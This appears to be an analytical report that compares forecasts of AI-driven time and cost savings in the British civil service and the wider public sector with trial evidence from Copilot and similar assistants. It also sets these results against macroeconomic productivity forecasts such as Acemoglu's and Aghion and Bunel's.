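Copilot in late 2024 was an early product, and AI models have improved greatly since then. METR's pilot comparing a newer model with an older one showed that the gain can be large on a suitable task.

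Better models mainly raise p, the proportion of time saved on each use. When staff do 30% of their suitable work with the assistant, the formula gives a saving of 55 minutes a day even if the assistant finishes every task instantly and without mistakes. Reaching the 89 minutes in the forecast would also require more use, or tools that can help with more kinds of work.

The results published in 2026 give little sign that the gap is closing in ordinary office work:

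- Users of Gennai in Japan reported no larger savings in August and September 2026 than British Copilot users had nearly two years earlier.
- *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, a survey of workers in general published in February, found that people who had used generative AI in the previous week worked 3.8% less because of it. Across all workers, including those who had not used it, the reduction was 1.4%, or about six minutes of a 444-minute day. Some users reported savings of more than 20%, so large gains exist, but few people have them.
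- *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports a trial of an assistant built for policy and development research. The researchers invited some people to use it and put others on a waiting list. The two groups reported no significant difference in the time that AI saved them.

The AVA comparison included invited people who never used the assistant, and the question was about AI tools in general. Only about a tenth of the people in the study never used AI for work, so most of those on the waiting list presumably had another AI tool. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding one more assistant, which may be close to zero for people who already have a good chatbot.

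The DWP and Redbox evaluations, though published in 2026, cannot settle the matter because they cover tools of the winter of 2024–25.

Agents are the best reason to expect a larger change. An official has to remember to open a chat assistant, but a department can set up an agent to run on every application. Usage then depends on the department's decision rather than hundreds of people's habits, and could approach 100% for that task. Agents connected to case systems can also do work that a chat assistant cannot do.

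With full use, the hypothetical grants officer saved 149 minutes a day, 72 of them from software linked to her case files. An office assistant without that link could save her at most 77 minutes, or 23 if she used it for 30% of the work. An agent that checked every application for missing documents would save up to 72 more minutes, whether or not she remembered to use it.

Users at the Department for Business and Trade said they would need AI that worked with departmental systems to get the most out of it. But there is little evidence from government on such tools. Participants in the Government Digital Service's trial who tried agents had trouble identifying which documents an answer came from. Officials would then have to trace the source themselves, which adds to the time spent checking.

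Checking agents' output could limit the time they save, even when they work well. In Ledingham and colleagues' simulated redesign of civil service roles, the extra assurance work slightly outweighed the cut in administration. An agent whose output needs only spot checks would save much more time, and departments could measure any saving by timing cases from start to finish before and after they introduce one.

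### Definition or error

Figures from several studies illustrate roughly how much each cause contributes. The calculation starts with the 182 minutes a day that public employees spend on activities AI could support.

| Step | Minutes a day | Why the figure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on activities AI could support | 182 | |
| Time saved if AI halved all of it | 91 | Definition: time saved is less than time spent |
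| Time saved if AI cut it by 34% | 62 | Forecasting error: the tool saves less than the scorers thought |
| The same, if staff used AI for 30% of the work | 19 | Use: the trials did not meet the forecasters' condition |
| The same, after 5 minutes of novel tasks | 14 | Omission: forecasters do not count new work |

The 50% comes from the rule in *GPTs are GPTs*, the 34% is the saving on the report exercise at Ireland's central bank, and the 30% is the share of licence holders active on a working day at the Department for Business and Trade. The five minutes is invented. The result, 14 minutes, is within the cross-government trial's range of 9 to 21 minutes per licence and close to the 15 minutes measured in the 66 companies. Some of that agreement is luck, since the inputs come from different countries and tools.

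Just over half of the fall, 91 of 168 minutes, is a difference of definition, because the 41% is not a saving. Low use accounts for 43 minutes and forecasting error for 29, but that split depends on the order of the steps. If the table applied the 30% first, low use would account for 64 minutes and forecasting error for 9.

The forecast savings depend on staff using the tools regularly, so the error lies with people who ignore that condition, such as a minister who quotes the full saving for a tool that most staff open only occasionally. The forecasters' own errors were smaller. They overrated what the tools of 2024 could do with data, and they left out novel tasks.

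The forecasts also got some occupations badly wrong. The Tony Blair Institute's forecast for professionals fits the savings reported in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* if professionals used AI for about a tenth of the work the institute thought it could take over. For administrative staff, the forecast fits only if they used AI for 4% of that work. This seems implausible for people who already used AI, so the institute probably overestimated how much of an administrator's work AI could take over.

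## Whether saved minutes become output or money

Users in the British cross-government trial reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The public benefits if officials spend that time on useful work. A department's spending falls only if it pays for fewer hours of work, and one official finishing a briefing early seldom leads to that.

### What users did with the time

In the early 2025 survey at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), 1,541 users said how they had spent their saved time. Of these, 89% had moved on to other work tasks, and around 60% mentioned improving the quality of their work or planning ahead.

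People could choose several answers, so the percentages don't show how many minutes went to each use. An official who spent five of her 26 saved minutes answering a letter and the rest chatting would still count towards the 89%.

The Department for Work and Pensions also interviewed 19 users, whose workloads had generally not shrunk. They finished administrative tasks sooner and spent the time on project delivery, planning or support for senior leaders. One said Copilot gave them time for important but less urgent tasks that would otherwise have waited. Others took on extra responsibilities, or took breaks they used to skip. One user asked colleagues for help less often, which probably saved the colleagues time too.

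Some interviewees at the Department for Business and Trade used the time they saved for work they considered more valuable. Others used it for training or a lunchtime walk, which may bring benefits later, but a three-month pilot is too short to show them.

The department found no robust evidence that the savings were improving productivity, but it had not made this a key aim and had collected little data on it. That caveat appears in the body of the evaluation but not in its summary. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) also omits it, and its headline, which announces "no productivity improvement", overstates the finding.

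The department asked six staff without Copilot licences, and none had noticed productivity gains among colleagues who had them. Six people could easily miss a saving of 26 minutes a day in someone else's work.

The Australian Treasury's evaluators also found no clear evidence of better work outcomes in their 2024 trial. One reason they gave, according to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain needed to justify licence cost*, is that work usually goes through further revisions before it is final. Several people may change a briefing before a minister reads it, which makes it hard to tell what the assistant contributed.

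### Why public output is hard to measure

Statisticians can measure a company's output by its sales, adjusted for price changes. Most public services have no price. For services that people use individually, such as operations or school places, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts activities and weights each kind by its cost:

G = Σ (cᵢ × gᵢ)

G is the growth in output, cᵢ is activity i's share of spending, and gᵢ is the growth in the number of times staff carry it out. Suppose a benefits office spends 60% of its budget on new claims and 40% on reviews. If it handles 5% more claims and the same number of reviews, its output rises by 3%. Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in inputs, meaning staff, goods and equipment. If the office's inputs stay the same, its productivity also rises by 3%. For some services, statisticians also adjust for quality, using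 measures such as exam results or survival rates.

Defence, policy advice and much central administration have no output that is easy to count. Statisticians have traditionally assumed that the output of such services equals their inputs, so an AI assistant cannot change their measured productivity.

| What staff do with the time saved | Effect on measured productivity |
|---|---|
| Handle more benefit claims | It rises |
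| Write clearer letters to claimants | None, unless a quality adjustment captures it |
| Give ministers better advice | None, because statisticians assume that output equals inputs |
| Handle the same number of claims in fewer paid hours | It rises, because inputs fall |
| Give the same advice in fewer paid hours | None, because measured output falls along with inputs |

Most of the British Copilot users worked in central offices, where the statistics are least able to detect a change.

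The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) commissioned the diaries of working time that the Turing Institute later used, and a pilot survey of management in public bodies, which ran from April to July 2024. In that survey, 42% of organisations had tested, used or planned to use AI. The most common obstacles to better management were cost (58%) and too little time to think about improvements or carry them out (41%).

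The review also noted that there was no agreement on whether the large AI gains the government expected were feasible, or what they would cost. Neither survey measures output, but the diaries date from February 2024, before most staff had an assistant, so the ONS could repeat them to see whether public employees now spend less time on records and email. It has said only that it will review how often to run the survey.

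The Public Accounts Committee's *Government services* (December 2025), a report by the MPs who examine public spending, found that departments' cost information was high-level and geared to controlling total spending. A department that doesn't know what it costs to answer a letter cannot tell whether Copilot has reduced that cost.

### Freed time and cashable savings

The UK Treasury distinguishes cash-releasing efficiencies, its term for cashable savings, from non-cash-releasing ones, which let staff do more or better work for the same money. Only cash-releasing efficiencies can fund a tax cut or another department's budget.

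If 17 officials each save 26 minutes a day, they free up 442 minutes, almost exactly one person's working day. If they all process the same kind of application, their manager can leave the next vacancy unfilled and share out the work. If they have different jobs, such as lawyer, press officer and economist, the others can't cover a vacancy, and the saved time stays in 17 separate pieces. At the more cautious averages for the British trial, 9 to 21 minutes per licence, it takes roughly 21 to 49 people to free up one working day.

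Time savings are easier to turn into money when a tool takes over a whole job. The government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) tells departments writing business cases to value time savings at average salaries. It allows them to count the gain as a cut in staff only "in extreme cases", for example if a chatbot led to the closure of a call centre. The guidance describes a system at the charity Citizens Advice Scotland that reduced annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000. But the charity moved advisers from the contact centre to frontline work, so some of the money may now be spent there instead.

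### A licence that pays for itself in 13 minutes

The strongest argument for buying licences anyway is that they are cheap compared with staff. The Australian Treasury estimated that a licence for a mid-level official would pay for itself if the official redirected about 13 minutes a week to higher-value tasks. That is about 11 hours a year, worth about A$550 to A$670 on the salary range iTnews gives for this grade (A$94,300 to A$114,243), so the licence must have cost roughly that much.

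The estimate assumes that a redirected minute is worth what the department pays for it. A more general version is:

M = 13 ÷ v

M is the number of minutes a week the assistant must save, and v is the average value of a freed minute as a share of its salary cost. If the freed minutes go to tasks as useful as the rest of the employee's work, v is 1, and if they are wasted, it is 0.

| Average value of a freed minute | Saving needed a week | Saving needed a day |
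|---|---|---|
| Its full salary cost | 13 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Half | 26 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| A quarter | 52 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| A tenth | 130 minutes | 26 minutes |

If Australian officials saved the 9 to 21 minutes a day per licence estimated for the British trial, the licence would break even with v, the share of freed time put to good use, between 0.12 and 0.29. The randomised experiment in 66 companies found a saving of about 15 minutes a day on email, which gives a break-even share of 0.17.

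That threshold is low, and users' accounts of moving to planning and project work suggest that many would meet it. The Treasury thought the benefits were "likely" to cover the cost, but it did not measure how much time Copilot saved, and most of its managers saw no change in their teams' efficiency.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of training, support and security. The Treasury had little money for training during the trial, and its evaluators suggested aiming any future rollout at particular staff and uses. Junior staff earn less, so they would need to save more minutes to cover the cost of the same licence. A department that already offers a free chatbot should count only the additional minutes that the paid assistant saves.

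The department pays for the licences in cash but gets the benefit as saved staff time. If its budget is fixed, it has to cut other spending to buy the licences, even when they are good value.

### From hours to billions

Forecasters convert saved hours into pounds by multiplying them by staff costs. The Tony Blair Institute started from a public-sector wage bill of £240 billion in 2022–23. Excluding short-staffed professions, it forecast a saving of a sixth of working time, worth £41 billion a year. It estimated that technology, training and redundancies would cost an average of £4 billion a year in the current parliamentary term and £7 billion a year in the next. In the long run, running costs would be about £4 billion a year, leaving a net annual saving of £37 billion.

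The institute's headline £41 billion is a saving on the wage bill, so the government would see the money only if it cut the workforce by about a sixth, or roughly a million people. The institute acknowledged this and suggested that the government could instead spend the gain on more frontline staff. The £41 billion is therefore the most that ministers could choose to take as cash, assuming that public bodies use AI fully.

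The £41 billion is based on the forecast saving of 89 minutes a day. Scaled down to the 26 minutes that trial users reported, it becomes about £12 billion. At 9 to 21 minutes per licence, it falls to between £4 billion and £10 billion, and the lower end would barely cover the running costs of the institute's plan. But rolling out office software alone would cost less than that plan, which also included sensors and robots.

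For the civil service, the *Digital and Data Benefits framework* estimates AI's potential benefit at £6.3 billion a year, based on the task scores that Ledingham and colleagues gave to job adverts. Of this, £5.2 billion is productivity gains and £1.1 billion is cost reductions. Only the cost reductions, which equal 5.3% of estimated spending on salaries, would clearly lower spending. Ledingham and colleagues judged that AI could do the entire jobs of 6.7% of civil servants, so the £1.1 billion may represent those people's pay, if they earn about a fifth less than average.

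The guidance equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would value an hour of a civil servant's time at £1,000. Ledingham and colleagues had estimated 5.2 million hours a week. Over 52 weeks that works out at about £19 an hour, a plausible wage, so the guidance evidently left out "a week".

Ledingham and colleagues' estimate works out at about 13 hours saved a week for each of some 400,000 people. At the same £19 an hour, saving 26 minutes a day instead would be worth about £0.9 billion a year, and saving 9 to 21 minutes a day would be worth between £0.3 billion and £0.7 billion.

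### Where the £45 billion came from

The largest figure in the British debate is £45 billion a year. It began as an estimate of what the public sector was missing by being slow to digitise, though newspapers and ministers often treat it as a target for AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (21 January 2025) estimated "over £45 billion per year of unrealised savings and productivity benefits", or 4% to 7% of public spending. Achieving this would require "full potential digitisation" of public services, and most of it would come from reducing manual work by public servants.

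By March, the figure had changed slightly. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, spoke of "up to" £45 billion in savings and productivity benefits in a speech covered in UKTN's *Government turns to AI to save £45bn in public service spending* (2025). The article's headline presented the whole sum as a saving in spending.

A written answer to a member of the House of Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), breaks the figure down into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online, and £6 billion from reducing fraud through digital checks. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. The government had analysed the civil service and used case studies to scale the results up to the whole public sector. It expected a "sizable proportion" of the savings to be cashable but gave no number, and it was still working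 out how much investment they would need.

No published breakdown shows how much of the £45 billion depends on AI. Automation accounts for £36 billion, almost four-fifths of the total, but ordinary software can also automate many routine tasks. The 2026 guidance puts the potential of "AI and automation" at £23.7 billion in the wider public sector, in addition to the £6.3 billion for the civil service. Together these make £30 billion, two-thirds of the £45 billion, but the guidance doesn't separate AI from other automation either.

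Of the £23.7 billion, £13.6 billion is for health, £7.5 billion for education and £2.6 billion for the police. The guidance assumes that public bodies automate 25% of tasks in health, about a third in education and 29% in the police. The Tony Blair Institute assumed the government would not turn time saved in short-staffed jobs into money, and these jobs include doctors, nurses and many teachers. Much of the £23.7 billion could therefore lead to shorter hours and better care but save very little money.

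| Estimate | Value a year | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Blair Institute, July 2024 | £41 billion, or £37 billion after costs | Fullest use of AI, and about a million fewer staff |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, January 2025 | Over £45 billion | Full digitisation of public services, including changes that need no AI |
| *Digital and Data Benefits framework*, April 2026, civil service | £5.2 billion in productivity and £1.1 billion in lower costs | Full use of AI on the tasks that a model scored as suitable |
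| *Digital and Data Benefits framework*, April 2026, wider public sector | £23.7 billion | Automation of a quarter to a third of tasks in health, education and the police |

### What the budgets counted

The Treasury did not include the £45 billion in its spending plans. In April 2025, a minister said in an answer on Parallel Parliament that the figure represented long-term potential and that it was for the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent forecaster, to judge the fiscal effects. When asked why the June 2025 spending review had left the figure out, the Treasury again called it a long-term estimate (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025).

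HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) sets out efficiencies that departments agreed to deliver, worth almost £14 billion a year by 2028–29, less than a third of £45 billion. The NHS accounts for £8.95 billion of this, which it will reinvest in healthcare. Its plan includes new technology, better use of operating theatres and less spending on agency staff, but gives no separate figure for AI.

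Where departments did put a number on AI, it was small:

| Department | AI saving by 2028–29 | Source of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | £19 million a year, non-cash-releasing | Staff using AI for everyday tasks |
| Science, innovation and technology | £7 million a year | Summarising, drafting and repetitive processes |
| Environment | £7 million a year | AI and automation in licensing and approvals |
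| Treasury | £6 million a year | AI and automation, including draft replies to letters |
| Housing | 500,000 hours a year, with no separate value | Note-taking, error checks and routine tasks |

The four sums of money total £39 million, about 0.3% of the £14 billion. The housing ministry's 500,000 hours equal about 300 full-time jobs. Other departments include AI in larger programmes, such as £177 million a year for digital improvements to services at the DWP and £121 million for digital reform at the Ministry of Justice. Adding both in full brings the total to £337 million, or 2.4%.

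The science department, which published the £45 billion estimate, expects AI and automation to save only 1.3% of its own planned 2025–26 budget by 2028–29. It expects them to cost £1 million more than they save in 2026–27. The comparison is a little unfair, since the £45 billion has no deadline and covers the whole public sector. But officials who have to deliver a saving by a fixed date evidently made a much more cautious forecast.

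The Cabinet Office said it would invest the time that AI saves, while the Treasury expected to scale back the central team that handles letters. The Treasury also has to cut its administration budget by 10% in real terms by 2028–29, whether or not AI saves any time. If it succeeds, its accounts won't show how much of the cut came from AI and how much from doing less.

### What MPs and auditors have found so far

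Parliament's reports of 2025 and 2026 mostly criticise the planning, because there are few results to examine. Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs in October 2025 that the claimed £45 billion in AI savings was a "huge amount", since most government spending goes on salaries and infrastructure. Fudzilla's *UK’s £45bn AI savings claim torn to shreds in parliament* (2025) reported that witnesses doubted the savings could be achieved without real cuts.

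The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (June 2026) concluded that the government lacked a detailed, measurable plan for its digital reforms, and criticised how little it had disclosed about their funding. The committee dismissed the claim of £45 billion in savings as "minister-led hype", according to WireByte's *UK Gov Digital Savings Hype Criticized by MPs* (2026).

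In March 2026, the Public Accounts Committee examined the £6 billion in fraud savings and was not confident that all public bodies could achieve such savings, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*. This part of the £45 billion should be the easiest to turn into money, because it consists of payments the government would stop making.

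Wider productivity figures are not encouraging either, though they can't isolate AI's effect. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research group, the government's plans would not return English hospitals to their pre-pandemic productivity until 2028–29. Provisional official data suggest the recovery has slowed or stalled.

Checks on whether particular AI savings appeared are harder to find. The Department for Business and Trade's August 2025 evaluation of Copilot left out value for money, which the department was still assessing. The 2026 guidance helps departments estimate benefits before they buy a system, but it doesn't cover tracking them afterwards. The Treasury has promised to publish efficiency targets and plans every two years, so the next set should appear in 2027. Departments that did not record staff hours and output before they bought the licences will have little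 to compare the results with.

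## What this means for forecasts of AI's economic effects

Economists forecast AI's effect on national growth from the same three quantities as the government forecasts: how much work AI could help with, how much of that work people will use it for, and how much they will save by using it. Several also take their task scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. The government trials are therefore relevant to these forecasts too, although civil servants at desks are a small part of any workforce.

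### Acemoglu's formula

The best-known cautious estimate comes from an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024, used a version of Hulten's theorem. The theorem holds that when one part of an economy becomes more efficient, the whole economy gains in proportion to that part's share of GDP. For AI, this gives:

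productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital together. Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by an average of 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a saving of 66p on every £100 spent on production. That would raise TFP by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

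Each of the two numbers is itself a product. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) set out the four terms behind them:

- Tasks exposed to AI account for 19.9% of GDP.
- AI would pay for itself on 23% of those tasks. This figure comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images.
- Where people use AI, it cuts labour costs by 27%. This is halfway between a 14% gain for customer service staff and a 40% gain for analysts.
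- Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of the exposed tasks. The 2024 version of Acemoglu's paper used 57%, which gives a total of 0.70%, and the published 14.4% implies about 53%.

The 23% corresponds to the term in the formula for one worker's saved time that gives the share of occasions on which an official uses her assistant. But the 23% measures whether AI is worth its price. Trial users paid nothing for their licences, and they left the assistant unused for other reasons, such as forgetfulness and distrust.

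### Why other forecasts are larger

Aghion and Bunel put their own values into the same four terms and got 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's 2024 result. They assumed that 60% of tasks are exposed instead of 19.9%, which triples the result. Because computing costs are falling by about 22% a year, they assumed that AI would be profitable on 50% of exposed tasks, which multiplies the result by 2.2. They also assumed that AI would save 40% of labour costs, which multiplies it by 1.5.

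The exposed share is therefore the input that matters most, and it is also the one researchers agree on least. The 60% figure comes from a study that scored the abilities each job needs rather than its tasks, and Aghion and Bunel acknowledged that it is not a share of GDP. Their 40% saving includes the GitHub Copilot web-server experiment, which Acemoglu left out because the task was so narrow. Across all the values they found plausible, Aghion and Bunel's estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

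Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gave more weight to how quickly firms will take up AI. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) assumed a 30% gain on each task and took each sector's exposure to AI from *GPTs are GPTs*. They projected that between 30% and about 60% of firms in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany would be using AI by 2034. The low figure assumes that AI spreads as electricity did, and the high figure assumes that it spreads as mobile phones did. They counted only firms that use AI in their core business, not those whose staff occasionally draft an email with it. By that standard, many departments in the British trial of M365 Copilot would not count as having adopted AI.

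| Forecast | What it measures | Extra growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | Under 0.07 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | US TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | TFP | 0.68 (range 0.07 to 1.24) |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 | Output per hour, US and UK | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| *AI meets trade*, 2026 | Real income per person, OECD and G20 countries | 0.1 to 0.95 |

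The rows measure different things. Output per hour usually grows faster than TFP, because firms also buy equipment when their staff become more productive. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), an earlier OECD study, forecasts gains for the United States of 0.25 to 0.6 points in TFP, which is equivalent to 0.4 to 0.9 points in output per hour. The range in *AI meets trade* (2026), a newer OECD estimate, depends mainly on how far each country adopts AI.

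Some estimates don't use task scores. Aghion and Bunel also estimated that AI would add 0.8 points a year if it matched the American computing boom and 1.3 if it matched the electrification of Europe. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London works from firms' investment in software and data. His central estimate is up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted a talk by him.

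### Trial values in the formula

The government trials give rough values for two of the four terms, the two that helped explain the gap between forecasts and trials. Use was 30%, and the cut in time was 34%, or about 25% after allowing for an assumed five minutes a day of novel tasks.

| Inputs | Exposed share | Share done with AI | Saving when used | Labour share | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
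| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 53% | 0.66% |
| Trial values, with Acemoglu's exposure | 19.9% | 30% | 25% | 57% | 0.9% |
| Trial values, with the Turing Institute's exposure | 41% | 30% | 25% | 57% | 1.8% |
| Trial values, with Aghion and Bunel's exposure | 60% | 30% | 25% | 57% | 2.6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |

Multiplying the rate of AI use by the saving from using it gives 7.5% in the trials, 6.2% in Acemoglu's forecast and 20% in Aghion and Bunel's. On these two terms, the trials favour Acemoglu's more cautious forecast. They provide no evidence about the share of tasks exposed to AI, which changes the result threefold.

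The 41% row is the most consistent, because the 25% net saving assumes the Turing Institute's estimate of exposed time. The 60% row is probably too high, because a wider definition of exposed work includes tasks where the assistant helps less. All three trial rows assume that everyone in the economy has a licence and that the tools never improve beyond their 2024 versions.

American workers report savings of a similar size. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, generative AI saved 2.16% of all US working hours in the first quarter of 2026. That average includes people who never use it and equals about 10 minutes of a 444-minute day, compared with an average of between 9 and 21 minutes per licence in the British trial.

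Multiplying 2.16% by a labour share of 57% gives a TFP gain of 1.2%, nearly twice what Acemoglu forecast for a decade. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) used a fuller model to calculate that the 5.4% of working hours that users said they saved implied a 1.1% productivity gain across the workforce.

The official numbers do not show a gain of that size. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, the reported saving rose by 0.54 points, which by the same arithmetic should have added about 0.3% to TFP. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reported that TFP grew by only 0.07% over those four quarters, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their staff and machines. Other things may have held productivity down that year, but the result is what one would expect if workers overstated their savings or if much of the saved time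 did not lead to more output.

### What does not carry over from ministries

A forecaster who applies a civil service result to the whole economy has to adjust for several differences between the two, some of which raise the estimate and some of which lower it.

Every participant in the trials had a licence, and many had volunteered. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of the American workforce used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. Forecasters therefore have to multiply the saving per licence by the share of workers who have the tool.

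Savings also vary widely by industry. In the same St. Louis Fed article that put users' savings at 5.4%, workers in information services saved 2.6% of their hours, while those in leisure, accommodation and other services saved 0.6%. Technology firms and banks employ far more programmers than ministries do, and programmers in the British trials reported saving about twice as much time as office staff did.

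Pilots of an assistant that staff must remember to open are also a poor guide to the effects of software that an employer builds into the work. At the American customer service firm behind Acemoglu's 14% figure, the assistant suggested replies during customers' chats, and the gain rose to about 25% after three months.

Companies can also use saved time differently from government offices, because they can sell what their staff produce. An insurer that handles claims faster can cut its prices and win customers, whereas a benefits office that works faster still has the same claimants. However, Filippucci and colleagues found in 2024 that the national gain shrinks if AI helps only a few sectors, such as finance and IT, because customers want only so much of their services and spending shifts towards work that AI barely improves.

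### The case for marking forecasts down

On one reading of the trials, a forecaster should start with the time workers spend on tasks exposed to AI, then reduce it for low use, for checking and novel tasks, and for saved time that produces nothing. The trial values imply that British public employees save about 14 minutes a day. If half of that time goes into work as useful as the rest of the day, the gain is 7 minutes, or 1.5% of the working day.

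The best 2026 evidence for this reading is a survey by Bick and colleagues. In four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed American workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they did with generative AI. Exposure scores explained between 7% and 44% of the variation in AI use between tasks, depending on which score was used. No more than 70% of the workers who did any given task used AI for it.

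The scores were furthest off for clerical jobs, which matter most to government forecasts:

| Occupation or task | Use predicted from exposure | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Insurance claims and policy processing clerks | 61% | 34% |
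| Checking documents for accuracy or compliance | 28% | 8% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that strict procedures, confidential data and weak incentives keep these workers from using AI. The Tony Blair Institute forecast its largest savings for administrative staff. But the figures may understate AI use, perhaps most of all in clerical jobs, because respondents may not have noticed AI built into their employer's software.

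Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, also found that exposure alone is a weak predictor of AI use. Exposure scores explained only 14% of the differences in use between occupations. Adding the cost of using AI and how productive workers already were for their pay raised this to 60%.

There is less evidence on how much saved time becomes output. Danish payroll records showed no effect of AI on pay or hours, and the St. Louis Fed found that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity in companies' earnings calls were about future gains. Imas suspects in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that experiments show larger gains than national data because they use narrow tasks and give participants prompting and training that most workers lack.

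Forecasters can easily discount an estimate for low use twice. The British average per licence already accounts for people who didn't use Copilot, so multiplying it by an adoption rate among licence holders would count low use again.

### The case that the trials are out of date

Trials of 2024 tools may instead understate what newer models and reorganised work can do. Reported time savings across the US workforce grew by a third in a year, from 1.62% of work hours to 2.16%. Most of that growth probably came from new users, since the average user's weekly hours using AI at work did not increase.

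Bick and colleagues also found signs that use spreads from one task to another. Among current users, those who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, out of the 4.7 tasks an average worker does. Whether a worker used AI for a task depended far more on the worker than on the task. If people mainly need to learn how to use AI once, a three-month trial measures them while they are still near the start.

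The size of the gain per task is harder to pin down. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in the leading models cut the time a task took by a further 8%. The study projects this trend five years ahead, to a productivity gain of 175%, and puts it into Acemoglu's formula:

19.9% × 175.1% × 57% ≈ 20% over ten years

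This is about 30 times Acemoglu's result, and two choices explain much of the difference. The calculation leaves out the 23%, which assumes that people use AI for every exposed task. It also uses a productivity gain, which can exceed 100%, in place of Acemoglu's cost saving, which can't. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast needs 64% less time. Putting 64% into the formula gives about 7%, and also restoring the 23% gives 1.7%. That is still two and a half times Acemoglu's figure, and a fair measure of the gain that improved models alone could add.

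AI companies have published estimates based on their own users' chats. Anthropic estimated that AI adds 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to adhikars11 (2026), in *AI Economics*. Anthropic and Acemoglu used a similar share of tasks, but Anthropic's usage data implied that Claude made tasks 9 to 12 times as fast, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times in the experiments behind Acemoglu's figure.

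A ninefold speed-up is believable for a well-chosen request, such as a first draft of a standard contract, but it is a poor average for all the times a worker does that task, because people bring Claude the jobs it suits. Nobody timed the same users working without Claude, and a chat log ends before the user checks the result. Chat logs also give a distorted picture of which tasks people do. Bick and colleagues note that more than 15% of ChatGPT chats count as editing written material, a task listed for the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. The software that sorts the chats usually has no information about the user's job, so it puts a lawyer's brief and a scientist's paper in the same category.

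The strongest reason to expect larger savings than the pilots found is that departments could reorganise work around AI, but this is also the reason with the least data. Factories had electricity for decades before it made them much more productive. As Aghion and Bunel recount, owners at first kept machines lined up along a single drive shaft. Output rose from the 1910s, when small motors let owners put each machine where the work needed it. None of the large government trials changed how a department worked, so they measured AI's effect on work organised much as before. Forecasters therefore have good reason not to treat 26 minutes as a ceiling, but the factory example is no basis for choosing another number.

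### Productivity statistics in 2026

Official productivity figures have improved, and both sides of the debate over AI's economic effects can cite them. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a December release from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, put output per hour outside farming 2.4% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, up from the bureau's November estimate of 2.1%. Since late 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

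In Britain, output per hour rose by 2.5% over the same year, as output rose by 2.0% and hours worked fell by 0.5% (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, *Q3 2026*, 2026). Output per hour had grown by 4.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and by 1.6% in the year to the fourth. Swings like these are larger than any forecast in the OECD's range.

Some of the recent economic growth comes from making AI rather than using it. *UK economy grows 0.7 per cent in third quarter* (Young, 2026) reports that the ONS named AI and cloud firms among the drivers of growth. These firms' sales count towards GDP whether or not their customers save any time. In the United States, Fortune (2026) reported a Kansas City Fed analysis which found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the productivity pickup and called it "not yet broad-based".

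Comparing industries gets closer to measuring the effect of using AI. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* describes work by the St. Louis Fed, in which industries that reported saving one percentage point more of their working time had productivity growth 2.7 percentage points further above their pre-pandemic trend. Saving 1% of hours cannot by itself raise output per hour by 2.7%, so something else must explain part of the link. For example, fast-growing industries may adopt AI sooner. The correlation was 0.32, which leaves about 90% of the differences in productivity growth between industries unexplained.

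Revisions to productivity statistics can also be larger than the effect forecasters are looking for. In November the ONS adopted a new method for its headline productivity figures, because its main household survey had increasingly overstated the hours people work. The change raised average productivity growth for 2009 to 2019 from 0.7% a year to 1.3% (Taylor, 2026, *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*). This 0.6-point revision is nine times the yearly gain Acemoglu expects from AI, and nearly as large as Aghion and Bunel's central estimate. National statistics will not show for many years which estimate was right.

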